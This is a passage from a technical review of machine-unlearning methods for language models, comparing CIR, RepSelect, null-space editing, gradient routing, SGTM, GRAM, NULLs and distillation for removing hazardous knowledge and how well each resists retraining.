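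Rows and columns still correspond to individual coordinates, but a model spreads information across many coordinates. Their next method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), therefore removes directions. For each feed-forward matrix, CIR collects the input activations and output gradients on the forget set. It removes the part of each set along that set's average vector, then the part along its top principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. It removes 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and builds the update from what remains. The reasoning is that whatever most of the forget sentences have in common is probably not the hazardous fact in any one of them.

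The exact numbers hardly mattered between 12 and 48 components, but removing the first few activation components was essential.

In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, CIR had to stop once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, while the other methods could go to 3%. Sondej and Yang then retrained each model on related facts to see how much knowledge came back. After retraining, the remaining reduction in biology accuracy was 80 times as large with CIR as with the best alternative. The ratio is this large partly because the alternative had little lasting effect. Falling from a perfect score to guessing on a four-option test is a loss of 75 points, so the alternative's lasting reduction must have been around one point or less.

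Sondej and Yang warn that CIR's central assumption holds better for facts than for tendencies. A tendency such as deception may appear throughout the forget set, and CIR would then leave it alone along with the other common features.

### RepSelect step by step

RepSelect, which Sondej and colleagues published in June 2026, keeps the idea but shrinks directions gradually and needs only one update:

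1. Train a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set for one pass, so that the model openly shows the unwanted knowledge or behaviour.
2. With the adapter active, run the forget set through the model and add up the weight gradients of each feed-forward matrix, without applying them. Call the sum G.
3. Split G by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of outer products uᵢvᵢᵀ, each multiplied by a strength λᵢ. Find the k strongest.
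4. Shrink G along these directions on both the input side and the output side.
5. Remove the adapter and subtract a multiple of the filtered G from the original weights.

In a mixture-of-experts model, all the experts in a layer share one decomposition.

The shrinking in step 4 follows a formula that the paper calls soft collapse. For an input activation a,

a′ = a − Σᵢ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ)(a·vᵢ) vᵢ

where the sum covers the top k directions and λ_min is the smallest of their strengths. Each component keeps a share λ_min/λᵢ of its size. With strengths of 20, 2 and 1, the three components keep 5%, 50% and 100%. Everything outside the top k stays as it was. Output gradients get the same treatment with the directions uᵢ. Because the operation is linear, filtering the rows and columns of G gives the same result as filtering every token's vectors before adding them up.

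Shrinking one side turns G's strengths of 20, 2 and 1 into 1, 1 and 1. Shrinking both sides turns them into 0.05, 0.5 and 1, so the strongest direction in the update becomes the weakest.

Sondej and colleagues use k = 512. In their tests, raising k helped up to about 128, and values from there to 1,024 worked about equally well. The soft formula probably makes k easier to choose, since it barely changes directions near the cutoff.

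The paper now recommends a variant that it developed after the main experiments. This takes the directions from the gradients of the retain set and divides by λᵢ² instead of λᵢ. The squared strengths approximate the variances on retained text, and there is a good argument for dividing by a variance. Let f be the forgetting that a unit change along some direction produces, r the retain variance there, and x the size of the change. The forgetting is about f·x and the cost to retained text about r·x². To get the most forgetting for a given total cost, every direction should yield the same extra forgetting per unit of extra cost, which happens when

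x ∝ f / r

In the earlier example, f is 3 for the shared coordinate and 1 for the specific one. If the retain activations have variances of 9 and 0.04 respectively, the best changes are in the ratio 0.33 to 25, whereas ordinary training would use 3 to 1.

The variant was clearly better than a version that took its directions from the forget set at removing facts about real people and the study's two tendencies, and about equally good at removing hazardous knowledge. For facts about real people in Qwen3.5 9B, the probability of the correct answer after retraining was 23.8% with the variant and 37.5% with the other version.

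### What RepSelect achieved

The main experiments tested the original version on three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The five datasets covered hazardous biology, hazardous cybersecurity, facts about real people, advice on abusing animals, and sycophancy. The experiments compared it with five established methods, including NPO and RMU. All methods had the same damage limit, a KL divergence of 0.01 on Wikipedia text, and each got 30 tuning runs per model and dataset.

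Sondej and colleagues measured the average probability per token of the unwanted answer after retraining on related data. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect lowered it by 4 to 40 times as much as the best alternative, with a median of 10. These are the probabilities for hazardous biology in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | After unlearning | After retraining | After 4-bit quantization |
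|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0% | 16.8% | 14.7% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 14.8% | 14.0% |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% | 1.9% |

Here the lasting reduction was 13 points for RepSelect and 2 for NPO. MMLU accuracy hardly changed, at 63.8% compared with 64.0% before.

RepSelect also did better than the older methods on the same task with a budget as high as 0.3. The alternatives still left the probability above 11% after retraining, while RepSelect brought it down to 0.5%. This suggests that the older methods did not fall short only because the original budget of 0.01 was too strict.

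A filtered update still does serious damage if it is large enough. In this test, MMLU accuracy was 71.3% before unlearning. RepSelect reduced it to about 69–70% at budgets up to 0.03, then to 61.4% at 0.1 and 49.4% at 0.3, as one would expect if the remaining directions are also partly shared. The other methods stayed at around 70% throughout, so updates with the same KL divergence on Wikipedia text can cause very different losses of knowledge.

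Tendencies proved much harder to remove than facts. After retraining, the unlearned Llama model assigned harmful advice about animals an average probability of 17.8% per token, compared with 15.6% for the original model before any training. RepSelect still performed best here, because retraining raised the probability even further in the models it was compared with. Sondej and colleagues point out that a 13% reduction per token leaves only 0.1% of the original probability over a 50-token answer, since 0.87⁵⁰ is about 0.001. This calculation applies to one exact wording, but the model can express the same advice in many other ways.

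### Whether the strongest directions are really shared

RepSelect is motivated by the claim that the strongest directions in forget text are not specific to it, so changing them harms other abilities and removes little of the target. To support this, Sondej and colleagues ranked directions in layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B by their variance on hazardous biology text and compared the results with those for harmless biology text.

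| Rank of directions | Share of forget variance | Share of retain variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| 301–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |

According to the paper's text, the top 50 directions hold 36.4% of the retain variance, but in the table even the top 100 hold only 14.4%. The 36.4% would match the table if it were a share of the variance within these 400 directions, but the figures for Qwen3.5 9B don't match under that interpretation.

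More importantly, the ratio is highest for the top directions, so a developer who used the ratio from selective pruning would pick the top ten as the most specific to the target, not the least. Some of the decline in the ratio comes from how the researchers chose these directions, which was by their variance on forget text. Their activation measurements in Llama 3.2 3B show a similar pattern. Hazardous biology sentences activated the high-variance directions about twice as strongly as harmless sentences did, but activated the low-variance directions less strongly than harmless sentences did.

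The sentences that activate each direction most are also inconclusive. The paper describes the low-variance directions as encoding niche hazardous details, but in Qwen3 8B the top sentences for one of them include the textbook fact that *Bordetella pertussis*, which causes whooping cough, is a bacterium.

The better argument for avoiding the top directions is that changing them disrupts the model more on retained text. Each of the top ten holds about 0.45% of the retain variance, compared with 0.036% for each direction near rank 350, so a change of the same size is more than 12 times as disruptive along a top direction.

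If forgetting depends on the typical size of the forget activations along a direction, the rule x ∝ f/r turns this into a rough estimate. Ordinary training would change a top-ten direction about six times as much as one near rank 350, whereas the best allocation would change it only half as much as the one near rank 350. Under that allocation, the top ten would supply about 6% of the forgetting within these 400 directions, and those ranked below 100 would supply about two thirds. Each top direction is an efficient target when changed a little, but there are few of them, and ordinary training changes them far too much. RepSelect corrects this imbalance, even though the directions it suppresses distinguish hazardous text from harmless text.

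An experiment that confined updates to separate bands of directions supports the argument that changing shared directions does more damage. Within the damage limit, updates to lower-variance bands generally produced more forgetting than updates to the top, and less of the knowledge returned afterwards. An exception was advice on abusing animals in Qwen3.5 9B, where updates to the higher-variance bands produced more forgetting at first but retraining reversed more of it.

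The paper also measures where each method's changes fall. In Llama 3.1 8B, the older methods put 33% to 41% of their update in the top 50 forget directions, retraining put 34% there, and RepSelect put about 6%. These are shares of the update's squared size within the directions analysed, apparently 400, not within the whole update. An even spread over 400 directions would put 12.5% in the top 50, so the older methods put about three times that share there and RepSelect about half. Retraining and the older methods both concentrate their changes in these directions, which may explain why brief retraining reverses the older methods so easily.

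### Filtering the loss instead of the update

The minor-components method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of filter earlier, removing the average direction and the top principal components from the model's activations before calculating the forget loss. Changing those components during training therefore doesn't improve the forget loss. The method removes 8 directions in total for hazardous biology and 32 for cybersecurity.

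The researchers combined it with CIR and with CIR's usual loss on feed-forward outputs. They ran each combination until accuracy on the forget set was near chance, so the table shows roughly how much damage each one had done by that point. The model is Llama 3.1 8B and the target is hazardous biology.

| Method | MMLU | Loss on Wikipedia text (original = 1) | Forget-set accuracy | Forget-set accuracy after retraining |
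|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 1.000 | 64.0% | – |
| Loss alone | 58.7% | 1.364 | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| With minor components | 60.3% | 1.357 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| With CIR | 64.8% | 1.001 | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| With both | 64.5% | 1.001 | 22.8% | 26.4% |

CIR eliminated almost all of the collateral damage, while the minor-components method eliminated little of it. On cybersecurity, the minor-components method alone even lowered MMLU from 61.8% to 60.4%. This is probably because it filters only the loss, whereas CIR also filters the input activation a. An update is the outer product of g and a, so it shifts the output on other text by g (a·b), where b is that text's input activation. Filtering the loss removes common directions from g, which changes the direction of the shift, but a still contains everything that hazardous text has in common with other text, so the update affects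 just as many inputs as before.

The minor-components method makes forgetting last longer when CIR has already limited the damage. To check that the choice of directions matters, Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of middle-ranked or random directions instead of the top ones. On cybersecurity, accuracy after retraining was 31.6% with the top directions removed, 36.9% with middle ones removed and 37.6% with random ones removed. CIR alone gave 37.2%, so removing random directions was no better than removing none.

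Their explanation of CIR also accounts for both the low damage and the lasting forgetting. Suppose the inputs to a matrix have variance α along one direction, and the output gradients have average squared size β along another. The loss has a curvature of about α × β along a weight change that links the two directions, so it rises in proportion to α × β times the square of the change. The curvature on retained text determines how much damage the change does, and the curvature on the retraining text determines how quickly retraining reverses it. If retraining reverses 90% of a change along one pair of directions, it reverses only about 2% along a pair with a hundredth of the curvature. CIR keeps its changes to pairs with low curvature, so the changes do little damage and are slow to reverse, provided that retained text and retraining text vary along similar directions.

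### Protecting the directions that harmless text uses

Null-space editing starts from the retain set. The developer finds the directions V that retained activations occupy and multiplies the update by a projection that removes them:

ΔW′ = ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

If an activation lies entirely within those directions, the projection maps it to zero and the matrix's output does not change. But retained text may use so many directions that none are left for the edit.

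*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, measures how much space stays free. Earlier null-space methods, it argues, protect general web text but not the harmless science closest to the target. It therefore collects activations on harmless questions that each resemble a hazardous one, and protects the strongest directions until they account for a chosen share of the total squared length. With 500 questions and four models of 3 or 4 billion parameters, the residual stream had this much space left:

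| Share of squared length protected | Average share of dimensions left free |
|---|---|
| 90% | 85.8% |
| 95% | 73.4% |
| 99% | 41.0% |

These figures depend on the number of questions. At the 95% threshold, the protected part grew from 4.0% of the dimensions with 10 questions to 16.0% with 100 and 26.6% with 500, without levelling off. The method edits the attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers, where the paper reports that 92% of the space is free. But that figure comes from 100 questions, while the edits used 2,076, so the free space during editing was probably smaller.

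Protecting 95% of the squared length also guarantees zero change only in the protected part, and the rest can still be sizable. If an activation has length 10, the unprotected part typically has length √0.05 × 10, or about 2.2. At 99%, it typically still has length 1.

The edits themselves removed little knowledge. These are the results for the version that trains a projected LoRA adapter, at the 95% threshold:

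| Model | Hazardous cybersecurity questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Only Granite lost much of the target capability, and it lost twice as many points on MMLU. The projection protected subjects close to the target, but MMLU covers many subjects that the harmless questions did not.

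After the edit, Qwen3.5 4B complied with 3.9% of hazardous requests, down from 22.5%. According to the paper, the edit mainly taught the model to refuse. The model still complied with every harmless question, but this score counts any answer that isn't a refusal, even if the science is poor. An ordinary LoRA adapter without the projection didn't reduce compliance on harmless questions either, and the paper gives no MMLU score for that adapter. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the projection prevented any damage, which makes the paper's edits less useful than its measurements of free space.

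Taking the directions from harmless text guarantees protection only for that text. CIR takes them from forget text, which assumes that common features of hazardous writing are also common elsewhere. RepSelect's recommended variant combines the advantages of both. It measures how much a change along each direction would harm retained text, then shrinks the change along the more harmful directions instead of removing it, so it doesn't have to decide which directions are harmless.

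### Are the top components massive activations?

If the top components were the massive activations, CIR and RepSelect would work by sparing a few high-magnitude units. Their success would then be evidence that collateral damage comes mostly from changing those units, not from broad sharing.

The answer depends partly on where a method collects its vectors. The gate and up matrices receive normalized input, so a spike token's vector is about as long as any other, apart from the effect of the learned scales. In a 20-token sentence, the first token supplies about a twentieth of the total squared length, always in nearly the same direction. That direction could be one of the top ten in the Llama 3.1 8B table, which together hold 19.3% of the forget variance, but it could not account for all ten. In the block that writes the spike, however, the down matrix's input and output are not normalized,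 so the spike is very likely the top component there.

Subtracting the average vector first removes outlier features but barely reduces massive activations. If a channel holds 60 at every token, its average is 60, and subtracting it leaves nothing. But if a channel holds 1,000 at one token in 500 and zero elsewhere, its average is only 2, and subtracting it leaves 998 at the spike.

Sondej and Yang found that removing the average alone performed poorly, so channels that are always large can't explain CIR's success. Xiao and colleagues ran the opposite test, removing the top components but not the average. On biology, accuracy after retraining rose from 26.4% to 35.4%, which was worse than without their method. On cybersecurity, it barely changed, from 31.6% to 31.7%. They conclude that the average is critical, but another of their biology runs removed the average and one component and still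 reached 36.7%. The differences between runs look too erratic to support much of a conclusion. MMLU was also nearly the same whether or not the average was removed, so the test gives no evidence about collateral damage.

Massive activations are more likely to have affected the October 2026 measurements of free space, which do not subtract the average. In layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, four or five of 2,560 directions held 90% of the squared length, whether the sample had 10 questions or 500. In the other three models, reaching 90% took more than 300 directions with 500 questions. A few enormous values would produce this pattern, although outlier features could too. Gemma 3 4B depends on its massive activations, as Owen and colleagues showed, so protecting these directions would be worthwhile. But a developer who protected 90% of the squared length in that layer would protect little besides these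 directions, and would leave ordinary biology exposed to the change.

Two findings from Sondej and colleagues suggest that most of RepSelect's benefit comes from shrinking ordinary directions. In layer 19 of Llama 3.2 3B, a model that collapses without its massive activations, the strongest component translates into virology vocabulary, which would be unlikely for a vector that stays the same whatever the text. Shrinking more directions also keeps helping up to about 128, whereas the spike channels rise and fall together and so occupy roughly one direction.

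A developer could test whether massive activations explain the method's success by leaving the first token and other spike tokens out of the analysis, recomputing the components and repeating the unlearning. If the damage stays as low as before, massive activations were not the reason. None of these papers reports such a test or measures the angle between the top components and the spike vector. A developer can still add the spike token's normalized vector to the directions that the filter removes completely. This uses one direction out of thousands, and the update then leaves the matrix's output at that token almost unchanged.

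## Training a model so that a capability can be removed later

A developer who controls pretraining can decide in advance where the model will store a capability, and delete that part later. This requires labelled data and a new training run, so it can't help with a model that already exists.

### Data filtering

Removal methods are usually compared with data filtering, which leaves documents about the target capability out of the training data. A filtered model has no hidden knowledge from those documents for an attacker to recover, and it doesn't need editing after training.

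In practice, filtering can leave much of a capability in place. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained models from scratch without it. On a test of harmful capabilities, this reduced the model's lead over random guessing by only 33%, and the models kept their useful capabilities.

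Inaccurate labels are a large part of the difficulty. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Filtering with it would discard more than 8% of the training data. A stricter threshold for flagging would keep more harmless text but also let more hazardous text through.

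Filtering also produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of a company that wants to offer advanced virology to a vetted biosecurity lab and withhold it from everyone else. With filtering, the company would need two training runs. Producing every combination of four sensitive subjects, each either present or absent, would take 16.

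### Gradient routing

Gradient routing, introduced in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), trains one model on all the data but controls which weights learn from which text. The model makes its predictions as usual. As the error signal travels back through the network, the method multiplies it by a mask that depends on the text. A 1 in the mask lets the signal through and a 0 blocks it, so the weights beyond that point learn nothing from the text through that path.

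For removal, they used a recipe with three steps:

1. Add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train from scratch. On chosen tokens in the target texts, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on retained text to repair the damage.

One test of this method used a small model trained on children's stories, with stories that mention forests or trees as the target. When every target story was labeled, filtering those stories out of the training data made the capability hardest to restore by retraining. When some labels were missing, the routed model forgot more than the filtered one. The routed model also predicted the other stories less well, and this effect grew as more text was routed.

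In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on hazardous biology text by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94. The designated neurons had become shared components, presumably because they were also active and trained on ordinary text throughout. The method separated the two kinds of text only after the general damage was repaired: after 32 steps of training on web text and brief retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology and 0.03 higher on web text.

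### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues changed the method so that the model practises working without the designated part. Selective gradient masking (SGTM) reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the target, and treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | The whole model | The designated part only |
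| Labelled as safe | Everything except the designated part | Everything except the designated part |
| Unlabelled | The whole model | The whole model |

For target text, SGTM calculates all the gradients normally, then sets them to zero for every weight except the designated ones. The 2024 method instead blocked the error signal at the neurons' activations, which also changed the gradients in earlier layers and still let the down matrices learn from target text. After training, the developer sets the designated weights to zero to remove the capability.

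In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, a set-up that Wybitul and colleagues later adapted to vary entanglement. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text equally badly, so a higher figure means a greater loss:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | Other topics |
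|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | about 95% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models spent the saved compute on more text about other topics.

SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter, but it damaged neighbouring subjects far more than the biology-only filter did. Shilov and colleagues emphasize that SGTM gives the best trade-off, because it had the highest loss on biology at any given loss on retained text. A developer who mainly wants to keep medicine might still prefer the biology-only filter.

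SGTM's removal held up well under retraining. A model unlearned with RMU recovered the original biology loss after 50 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 350 for SGTM, 325 for the narrower filter and 350 for the broader one. Those 350 steps used about 91 million tokens of biology, roughly two thirds of the amount in the whole dataset, so this was closer to learning the subject again than to uncovering knowledge that was still there.

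### Why unlabelled text collects in the designated part

Routing is appealing partly because it tolerates missing labels. Cloud and colleagues propose that this is due to an effect they call absorption. The designated part of the model first learns some features of the target from labelled text. These features then help to predict unlabelled text on the same subject, which reduces the error there, so the rest of the model gets a weaker training signal to learn them.

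Training also favours this because gradients in a down matrix scale with neuron activations, so a neuron that already responds strongly to virology learns faster from it.

Shilov and colleagues tested absorption in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. They measured each gradient relative to the size of the weights it would change. Even without masking, Spanish text produced larger relative gradients in the designated part of the model than in the rest, and English text did the opposite. But the rest of the model received gradients of similar size from both languages, so size alone can't explain why it learned so little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the gradients' directions also matter.

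They also measured leakage, which is how much the model still learned from unlabelled text after deletion. With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After deletion, its Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Data filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

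Absorption may also explain the damage to neighbouring subjects, because it acts on legitimate medicine as well as mislabelled biology. Nine tenths of the non-biology text in the Wikipedia experiment was unlabelled, so the model could use the designated part to process it. The model probably used the biology features there for articles on medicine, and lost them when that part was deleted.

SGTM has another drawback for a developer who wants two versions of the model, one with the capability and one without. The default model was already poor at biology before deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%. A looser setup, with a larger designated part and fewer masked weights, had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after.

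### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, published in July, aim for one model that can serve as many. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives every layer a large feed-forward block that is always active, called the core, and one small block for each sensitive subject. The layer adds up the outputs of the active blocks:

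output = core(h) + Σᵢ mᵢ × moduleᵢ(h)

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. There is no learned router. Labels control the modules during training, and the developer chooses which to keep on afterwards.

During training, the core and the matching module together predict text on a sensitive subject. The module always learns from this text, but the core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). The core always learns from general text. In a fifth of the general-text batches, a randomly chosen module is also active and learns from the text, which trains the core to work with modules present.

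Both settings involve a tradeoff, which Roland and colleagues measured on children's stories. Removal worked best when the core never learned from sensitive text, but this weakened everything else. Letting the core always learn from that text made the model better at both the subjects it was meant to retain and those it was meant to forget. The second setting is directly relevant to shared components, because when a module took part in every general batch, the core came to depend on the modules. Deleting them all then cut the model's score on general text to 0.79, where 1 matches an ordinary model.

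These scores are compute ratios. Roland and colleagues record an ordinary model's loss throughout training and fit a curve to it. The compute ratio is then

compute ratio = (steps the ordinary model needed to reach the tested model's loss) / (steps in its whole run)

Roland and colleagues explain that a model with a ratio of 0.5 predicts text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. An ideal method would produce a ratio of about 1 on retained subjects and 0 on removed ones.

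A ratio well below 1 can still mean a small difference in loss, because loss falls slowly late in training. If loss falls in proportion to steps^−0.1, a model whose loss is 5% higher than the ordinary model's has a ratio of 1.05^−10, or about 0.61. If the ordinary model's loss is 3.0, this 5% increase raises perplexity from about 20 to 23. Deleting a module mainly affects technical words, such as "latency" and "viral" in one example that Roland and colleagues show, so the average loss understates the effect on those words.

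The story experiment, which used a 26-million-parameter model with four removable topics, gives the most complete comparison. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on target text as uncertain as possible. DEMix gives each subject its own block, without a shared core.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
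|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM closely matched filtering in every column. DEMix did badly throughout because each small block had to relearn the language from a small share of the data. Even filtering left a ratio of 0.78 on removed topics, because stories about aliens have much in common with other stories.

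### The 800M experiment

The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters. They trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. General papers went through the same processing as the sensitive ones, so a model couldn't gain an advantage just by learning how papers look. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core.

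GRAM nearly matched filtering on general, retained and removed subjects, with a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models. Roland and colleagues then retrained each model on about 500,000 tokens from each removed subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering, while retraining mostly reversed MaxEnt's removal. With its virology module on, GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology. But its training sampled the sensitive subjects at three or four times their normal share, so this score doesn't show that a small module learns as efficiently as an ordinary model.

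LoRA did equally well in this experiment. Roland and colleagues trained a base model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a separate adapter for each subject. Removing the virology adapter leaves a model that never saw the labelled virology text, so this method is data filtering with the subject added back later. They also swapped the modules, using adapters in GRAM and small feed-forward blocks in the LoRA method, and found little difference, so the results depended on the order and routing of the training rather than the kind of module.

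LoRA looks like the simpler choice for a developer who has complete labels and needs only one sensitive subject at a time. Roland and colleagues caution that small amounts of specialized data and a single pass favour adapters, which may lack the capacity for more training. GRAM's virology score stayed the same with all four modules active, although it had never been trained that way, whereas LoRA got worse in every category when the researchers added its adapters together.

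### When half the labels are missing

The clearest advantage for GRAM came from a test at 400 million parameters in which half of the training data had no labels. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general text. GRAM let the core and all four modules predict it and learn from it. With every sensitive subject then removed, these were the compute ratios:

| Method | General text | Removed subjects |
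|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | not stated | 0.85 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The filtered model's high score is expected, since it had learned normally from half of the sensitive text. GRAM was trained on the same unlabelled text and more, yet retained much less of it after deletion. Roland and colleagues attribute this to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly. To get good results, they also had to shrink the core slightly and make each module only 1.25% as wide as an ordinary feed-forward block.

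The labels were missing at random, which probably makes the test too easy. A real classifier would miss particular kinds of text, such as a hazardous method described in an engineering manual. If the labelled examples look nothing like the missed ones, the module may never learn the features needed to absorb the missed text. Roland and colleagues list this kind of label error as an open question.

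### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the fully labelled experiment at seven model sizes, with more training data for larger models. With GRAM, LoRA and filtering, general performance stayed close to the ordinary model's, while the ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. A plausible reason is that a small model improves on virology mostly by getting better at English, which it can also learn from general text, while a larger model learns more that is specific to virology.

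As Roland and colleagues acknowledge, larger models still predict the removed subject better than smaller ones in absolute terms. The ratio falls because the ordinary model used for comparison improves even faster with size.

The improvement in resistance to retraining also needs careful interpretation, because the attack used 500,000 tokens at every model size. That is about 22% of a subject's training text for a model with 50 million parameters but only 0.2% for one with 5 billion, so larger models would look more resistant for that reason alone.

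At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did better on retained virology than the trend predicted because its training had changed. Large models process a batch in several pieces and add up the gradients before each update. In the smaller GRAM models, all the pieces of a batch followed the same routing. This weakened learning in the modules, so Roland and colleagues compensated by showing the models more sensitive text. For the 5-billion-parameter model, they mixed pieces with different routing and kept each module's gradients separate. This fixed the weakness, but they forgot to reduce the extra text.

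A check at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Switching to mixed batches raised the retained score from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the removed score, which went from 0.70 to 0.69. The high score at 5 billion parameters is therefore not a benefit of scale. There was also only one run each at 2 and 5 billion, so the trend at those sizes is less certain than it looks.

### What a shared core keeps

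These methods try to keep all shared components in the part of the model that stays. In SGTM and GRAM, the model often predicts general text with the removable parts switched off, so it can't rely on those parts alone for grammar or for a massive activation that every prompt needs. Deleting the removable parts should therefore leave the high-magnitude units intact. None of these studies measured massive activations, but the models still scored well on general text after deletion, so a serious disturbance is unlikely.

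For the same reason, anything that the core can work out without the module survives. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) show this with single facts in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. Their models, called NULLs, have a shared set of neurons and a large pool of others, called "sinks" (unrelated to attention sinks). Each source of text uses a small, fixed selection from the pool. A billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia had 500 shared neurons per layer and a pool of 8,000, and each of about six million articles used 100 neurons from the pool.

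Unlike GRAM, NULLs let the shared neurons learn from all the training data. Training on other articles constantly overwrites what the shared neurons learn about a rare fact. The neurons selected for the article containing that fact face far less interference and learn it first. When Ghosal and colleagues instead used the neurons selected for the most similar other article, the model lost most of the facts found only in the original article. It kept facts that also appeared elsewhere or that it could infer. A model retrained without the article kept and lost the same kinds of facts.

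That is the right result for a copyright request, but it may be wrong for dangerous knowledge, where the goal is a model that can't help at all, however it acquired the ability. If a model can reconstruct a hazardous method from general chemistry and biology, neither filtering nor deleting a module prevents it from doing so.

Switching a selection off also leaves its weights in place. Someone with the model's files could switch it back on, so the weights would have to be permanently deleted before a public release, which these experiments didn't test. Each selection covers 1.25% of the pool, and selections overlap, so deleting the selections for 55 articles would erase about half of the pool (0.9875⁵⁵ ≈ 0.50) and about half of the neurons that every other article uses. GRAM's modules don't overlap, but a model can hold far fewer of them than of these selections.

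An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be vulnerable to this, as filtering is. In the LessWrong discussion of the post by Roland and colleagues, one participant argues that removal still helps, because the attacker has to provide a lot of material and the company running the model can watch for it. This argument doesn't apply to models people run on their own computers.

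Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to cleanly separate a dangerous capability from useful ones when they overlap heavily. Cloud and colleagues were similarly modest in 2024, claiming that routing might improve the trade-off but not eliminate it.

They also don't know how post-training affects the separation. All of the GRAM results measure how well pretrained models predict text. Teaching such a model to follow instructions could strengthen the separation, or it could weaken it if, for example, answers about medicine teach the core what only the virology module was supposed to hold. Ghosal and colleagues leave the same question open for NULLs. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will.

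### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation starts from an existing model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to reproduce its output probabilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports that after unlearning, a teacher can pass on its useful abilities without the knowledge still hidden in its weights.

The paper first shows why matching outputs isn't enough to remove a capability. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two models' outputs were nearly identical. When trained on Korean again, the bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A model that started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean as slowly as the English-only model. The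 two copying models behaved alike before the Korean training, so the difference must lie in what the bilingual model's weights already contained.

The researchers then replaced the ideal teacher with models that had unlearned Korean, or multiplication and division, by ordinary methods. Again, students that started from random weights relearned the removed capability much more slowly than their teachers.

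Training a student from scratch is expensive, so a cheaper version called UNDO damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The model is unchanged when α = 0 and entirely random when α and β are both 1. Raising α slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the data.

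Distillation makes the removal last but doesn't undo collateral damage. If the teacher lost its knowledge of immunology when it unlearned virology, the student won't learn immunology from it. The student starts from random weights and forms its own high-magnitude units, so there is no need to protect the teacher's during the transfer.

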